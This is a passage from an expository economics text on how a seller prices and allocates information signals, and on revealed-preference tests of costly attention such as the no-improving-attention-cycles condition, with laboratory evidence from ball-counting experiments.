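Let ρ be the share of buyers with value function V₁, and let ψ = V₁ − V₂ be convex. The seller charges buyer 2 all that F₂ is worth to him. Buyer 1 could buy F₂ at that price and gain E₂[ψ] − ψ(prior), so she has to leave him at least this much. The amount is never negative, because ψ is convex, so buyer 1 is willing to take part. Taking this loss into account, the seller chooses F₂ to maximise the expectation of

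V₂ − ρψ/(1 − ρ),

minus the cost of production. In the example, this amounts to treating the low-stakes buyer's prize of 1 as if it were 2/3.

The efficient choice of F₂ maximises the expectation of V₂ minus the same cost. The efficient objective is therefore the seller's objective plus the expectation of a convex function. By the usual argument, the efficient signal for buyer 2 is not strictly less informative than the one he gets, except possibly when there are ties. Buyer 1 gets his efficient signal.

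We still need to check that buyer 2 does not prefer F₁ to F₂. The seller chose F₁ to maximise the expectation of V₁ minus cost, and V₁ minus the function she used to choose F₂ equals ψ/(1 − ρ). Adding her two optimality conditions gives E₁[ψ] ≥ E₂[ψ], which is the condition for buyer 2 not to prefer F₁ at these prices.

With two states, Whitmeyer obtains a complete ranking. Buyer 1's efficient signal is more informative than buyer 2's, and buyer 2's signal becomes less informative when the seller cannot recognise buyers. With three or more states, only the weaker statements hold, and the seller may give buyer 2 a different kind of evidence.

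As before, the three states are equally likely, signal A reveals whether the state is 1, and signal B reveals whether it is 3. Producing either signal alone costs the seller 0.3, and producing both costs 3. All buyers earn 3 for correctly judging whether the state is 1. A quarter of them earn 9 for correctly judging whether it is 3, and the rest earn 3.6. Each signal raises the chance of a correct judgment on the question it answers from 2/3 to 1, so A is worth 1 to every buyer, while B is worth 3 to the first group and 1.2 to the second.

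Giving B to everyone is efficient. But if the seller sells B to the second group for 1.2, the first group will also pay no more than 1.2, and her average profit is 0.9. If she sells A for 1 and B for 3, the first group gains nothing by switching to A, and her average profit is 1.2. She therefore sells the second group A instead of B, and A is neither more nor less informative than B.

### Which allocations of information can be sold

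A seller with many types of buyer first needs to know which assignments of signals to types can be achieved through prices. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, proves that prices can achieve every assignment that gives higher types more informative signals. The main condition is that higher types are more willing to pay for additional information. The result doesn't require a buyer's payoff to equal the signal's value minus its price, so it also covers buyers whose attitude to money depends on how much they have left.

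The proof constructs the prices. Suppose the prize for a correct guess, t, ranges from 0 to 1, and the seller wants type t to buy a signal of quality x = t/2. For a given signal, the buyer's gain rises with the prize at the rate x. If the net gain from buying rises at this rate, t/2, and is zero at t = 0, it must be t²/4. The price is the gain minus the net gain, t × t/2 − t²/4 = t²/4, which equals x². Facing this price list, type t maximises tx − x² and picks x = t/2, as intended.

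In this example one can check the choice directly. For general signals, the derivative with respect to the signal may not exist, so the ordinary first-order condition may be undefined. Sinander replaces it with a condition on a whole range of types, each imitating a type slightly above or below its own. Prices set by the envelope formula make these small imitations collectively unprofitable to first order, and the condition on willingness to pay extends this to large imitations. The result holds for any finite number of states because it does not require signals to form a lattice.

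Prices can also support some assignments that are not increasing, as signals A and B showed, but those buyers have a reason to share their results. If a buyer of A and a buyer of B do so, the first gains evidence worth 1.2 and the second gains evidence worth 1. Sinander calls an assignment sharing-proof if no two types receive unranked signals, and proves that prices can support a sharing-proof assignment if and only if it is increasing. A seller who cannot stop customers from sharing results can therefore use only increasing assignments.

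### From prices to the cost of attention

Now replace the two buyers with one person who faces two tasks, and the prices with the effort that each signal costs her. A researcher cannot see this effort, but it cancels in the same way. Rearranged, the inequality becomes

E₁[V₁] + E₂[V₂] ≥ E₂[V₁] + E₁[V₂].

In other words, swapping the signals between the two tasks cannot raise her total payoff before costs.

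Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, turned this into a test. The researcher usually cannot see the signals either, but can record how often a person takes each action in each state. These frequencies give the probability of each state when she takes a given action, which Caplin and Dean call the revealed posterior. Treating each action as one result gives a revealed signal. It cannot be more informative than the true signal, but it may be less informative, since she may take the same action after different results. The revealed signal yields the same payoff as the true signal in the task where she made the choices, and no more in the other task. So if the inequality holds for the true signals, it also holds for the revealed ones.

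In their example, two states are equally likely. The first task pays 10 for a correct choice in state 1 and 20 in state 2, while the second pays 10 in either state. Someone chooses correctly two thirds of the time in the first task and three quarters of the time in the second, whichever state occurs. Her expected payoffs are 10 and 7.5, a total of 17.5. If she swapped the signals between the tasks, her expected payoffs would be 11.25 and about 6.67, a total of about 17.92. No cost of attention can explain this behaviour, because she attends more closely in the task where attention is worth less.

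With more than two tasks, comparing them in pairs is not enough to test whether someone's choices are optimal. Suppose three coins are hidden under cups, each equally likely to show heads or tails. Task 1 pays 2 for correctly calling coin 1 and 3 for coin 2. Task 2 pays 2 for coin 2 and 3 for coin 3, and task 3 pays 2 for coin 3 and 3 for coin 1. Seeing a coin adds half its prize to the expected payoff. Someone who looks only at coin 1 in task 1, coin 2 in task 2 and coin 3 in task 3 gains 1 each time. Swapping the coins between any two tasks lowers the total gain for those tasks from 2 to 1.5. But looking at coin 2 in task 1, coin 3 in task 2 and coin 1 in task 3 would raise her total gain from 3 to 4.5. Her actual choices could be optimal only if coin 2 cost more to inspect than coin 1, coin 3 more than coin 2, and coin 1 more than coin 3, which is impossible.

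The general condition is *no improving attention cycles*. For any list of tasks 1 to J, with task J + 1 being task 1 again,

Σⱼ Eⱼ[Vⱼ] ≥ Σⱼ Eⱼ₊₁[Vⱼ],

where Eⱼ now refers to the revealed signal in task j. To derive it, write down the fact that she prefers her own signal to the next task's signal in each task, and add up. Each cost appears once on either side.

Caplin and Dean prove that some cost of attention can explain the data if and only if this condition holds and every action she takes is best at its revealed posterior. They call the second requirement *no improving action switches*. The costs in their proof are shadow prices at which she would choose the observed signal for each task. Assuming that more informative signals cost at least as much, or that paying no attention is free, adds no further restriction. The test also covers people who gather evidence step by step, even if the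 researcher sees only the final choice.

The costs cancel only if she subtracts them from her payoff. With the multiplicative costs that Chambers, Liu and Rehbeck study, behaviour can fail the test and still be optimal. In the earlier example, someone accepts a slow but accurate signal at low stakes and refuses it when the stakes double, because the delay then reduces her payoff by more.

### What people do in the laboratory

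Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed subjects a screen of 100 red and blue balls and asked whether 49 or 51 were red, which were equally likely. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count carefully could find the answer. In the experiment on stakes, 52 subjects faced each of four rewards 50 times. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 probability points, each of which added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. For anyone who maximises expected utility, the payoff is therefore linear in probability points, whatever her attitude to risk.

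When a correct answer earns the same reward r in both states, the cycle condition is simple. If q is the share of correct answers, comparing two rewards gives

(r′ − r)(q′ − q) ≥ 0,

so accuracy must not fall as the reward rises. Across all subjects, it did not:

| Reward in probability points | 5 | 40 | 70 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67% | 71% | 72% | 75% |

When subjects were tested individually, 81% showed no significant violation of either condition, 17% significantly violated only the cycle condition, and 2% violated only the condition on actions. At the 5% level, chance alone would lead two or three of the 52 subjects to violate the cycle condition, but about nine did. So the theory seems to fail for a minority. The 81% is a generous count, because someone who guesses at random at every reward passes both tests, as does someone whose accuracy never changes.

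A stricter test checks whether attention responds to rewards. If a person has a fixed set of signals and can use any of them for free, there are no costs to cancel, so each optimality condition must hold separately. In the ball task, accuracy must then be the same at every reward. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) applied this test to existing experiments in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*. In Dean and Neligh's data, if subjects had attended to the 5-point task as they did to the 40-point task, their expected payoff in the 5-point task would have risen from about 3.3 to 3.6 points. The data reject a fixed capacity (p < 0.01) but satisfy both of Caplin and Dean's conditions in the aggregate.

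Caplin and colleagues found the same when people had to count balls, for prizes of both $10 and $20. They also rejected a fixed capacity at all four difficulty levels of a task about which shape appeared most often. In a task about how many equations were correct, the violation was not statistically significant, perhaps because people were already right more than 80% of the time at low rewards. When people judged the size of an angle, there was little evidence against a fixed capacity (p = 0.53 and 0.86). More effort may not help much with angles, or people may reach their limit even for a small reward. When researchers varied the penalties for errors made by an algorithm trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, the algorithm failed the fixed-capacity test, as the people counting balls had, but passed the other two tests.

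In *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, Dewan and Neligh (2019) varied rewards in much finer steps. For most subjects, performance did not fall as rewards rose. The evidence was mixed on whether information costs are continuous and convex, as many applied models assume.

### Adding an action

Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments comes closer to Whitmeyer's question about new options. The 28 subjects faced two choices, in random order. One was between actions a and b. Action a paid 50 points in either state, while b paid 30 or 40 in state 1 and 52 or 55 in state 2, depending on the treatment. The other choice added a third action, c, which paid 100 points in state 1 and nothing in state 2. Each subject made each choice 75 times.

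Action c is refining in every treatment, because it is best only when state 1 is more likely than state 2, and a was best at all of those beliefs before c was added. Adding c therefore makes every signal worth at least as much. Without c, there is little reason to study the screen, since b beats the safe action, a, by at most 5 points. With c, it is worth finding out which state is true, and anyone who finds that it is state 2 will want b.

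Dean and Neligh found that adding c raised the share of subjects choosing b in state 2 from 28.3% to 55.6%. In state 1 the share rose only from 4.8% to 6.6%. The effect had the same direction in all four treatments, but it was small and insignificant in one, and each treatment had only seven subjects.

If people's signals had stayed the same, adding the new action could not have made them choose any of the old ones more often. The same is true in the standard random-utility model, where choices vary because tastes do. In the aggregate data, subjects chose b more often after the new action was added, which rules out both explanations. Individually, 39% of subjects significantly violated the prediction. Dean and Neligh report that the experiment's data also broadly support both of Caplin and Dean's conditions.

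### What the choices reveal about costs

Data that pass the cycle test also bound the cost of attention. If someone is more accurate at a higher reward, the extra accuracy must cost at least what it would have earned her at the lower reward, since she did not acquire it there, and at most what it earned her at the higher reward. Going from 67% to 71% accuracy in the ball task therefore costs between 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 and 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 probability points. If we treat the subjects as one person and add up the steps, going from 67% to 75% costs between 2.7 and about 5.2 points.

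Particular cost functions make sharper predictions. A popular one, from the standard family, is proportional to the expected fall in Shannon entropy, which is −Σ p ln p for a belief with probabilities p. In the ball task, it implies that

ln[q/(1 − q)] = r/κ,

where κ is the unit cost of information. An accuracy of 67% at 5 points gives κ ≈ 7, which would imply more than 99% accuracy at 40 points. The actual figure was 71%. The individual data show a similar pattern. In 221 comparisons between two rewards for the same person, Dean and Neligh found 66 in which accuracy rose significantly more slowly than entropy costs predict, and only 8 in which it rose faster. In a separate experiment with 23 subjects and more possible numbers of red balls, people made more mistakes when the number was close to 50, although entropy costs imply that this should not matter.

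The standard family as a whole predicts that, if c is the same function at every prior, a moderate change in the prior will leave the posteriors unchanged and a large change will stop people from learning. Dean and Neligh tested this with 54 subjects by raising the probability of one state from 50% to 60%, 75% and 85%. Only about 30% of those predicted to stop learning always chose the action suited to the likelier state, compared with 0% to 13% of those predicted to keep learning. Among those predicted to keep learning, only one of six comparisons found a change in the posteriors that was significant at the 10% level. These results partly support the assumption that c is the same at every prior.

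Denti derived general conditions for testing whether costs are posterior-separable and applied them to experimental data. Posterior-separable costs were a convincing explanation in some situations but not in others, and Denti proposes a broader family of costs to account for some of the failures. *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition* (Mensch and Malik, 2023) provides a corresponding test for costs that depend only on the distribution of posterior means, as in one version of Curello and Sinander's model.

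Cycles can also be used to test a specific cost function. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) links each action to the menus in which the person sometimes takes it, and derives a set of equations from every cycle of links. For sufficiently smooth costs, the data are consistent with that cost function and a single utility function exactly when all the equations hold. A violation counts against the chosen cost function, whereas Caplin and Dean's inequality tests every cost that is subtracted from the payoff at once.

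### What a violation would refute

If someone becomes reliably less accurate when the stakes rise, then, sampling error aside, at least one of the assumptions behind the inequality is false for her. She may not choose the best signal for each task, or she may choose well but face a cost that multiplies her payoff or differs between tasks. Dean and Neligh presented all repetitions of a task together and randomised the order of the tasks, which should balance the effects of fatigue across many people. But a particular subject may have reached the highest reward when she was already tired.

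The researcher may also have the payoffs wrong, for example because people are risk averse. Rewarding them with probability points removes that problem only if they maximise expected utility. If the prior changes along with the stakes, the inequality no longer applies, because the cost of a signal may depend on the prior.

None of this would affect the result that adding a convex function to V raises the value of every signal, because that theorem is about payoffs and does not assume that anyone chooses signals well. When there are three or more states, switching to an unranked signal is a violation only if it also breaks the inequality, as it did with the three coins.

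Whitmeyer suggests a test that avoids attention costs. An experimenter gives people some bets and asks how much they would pay for a signal, then adds a refining bet and asks again. In the guessing problem, adding the bold bet raises the value of the signal of accuracy 0.9 from 0.40 to 0.45. If someone who values money linearly over such small sums offers less for the signal after gaining the bet, she is violating Bayes's rule or not maximising her expected payoff. An unseen cost of acquiring the signal could not explain the drop, because the experimenter supplies it.
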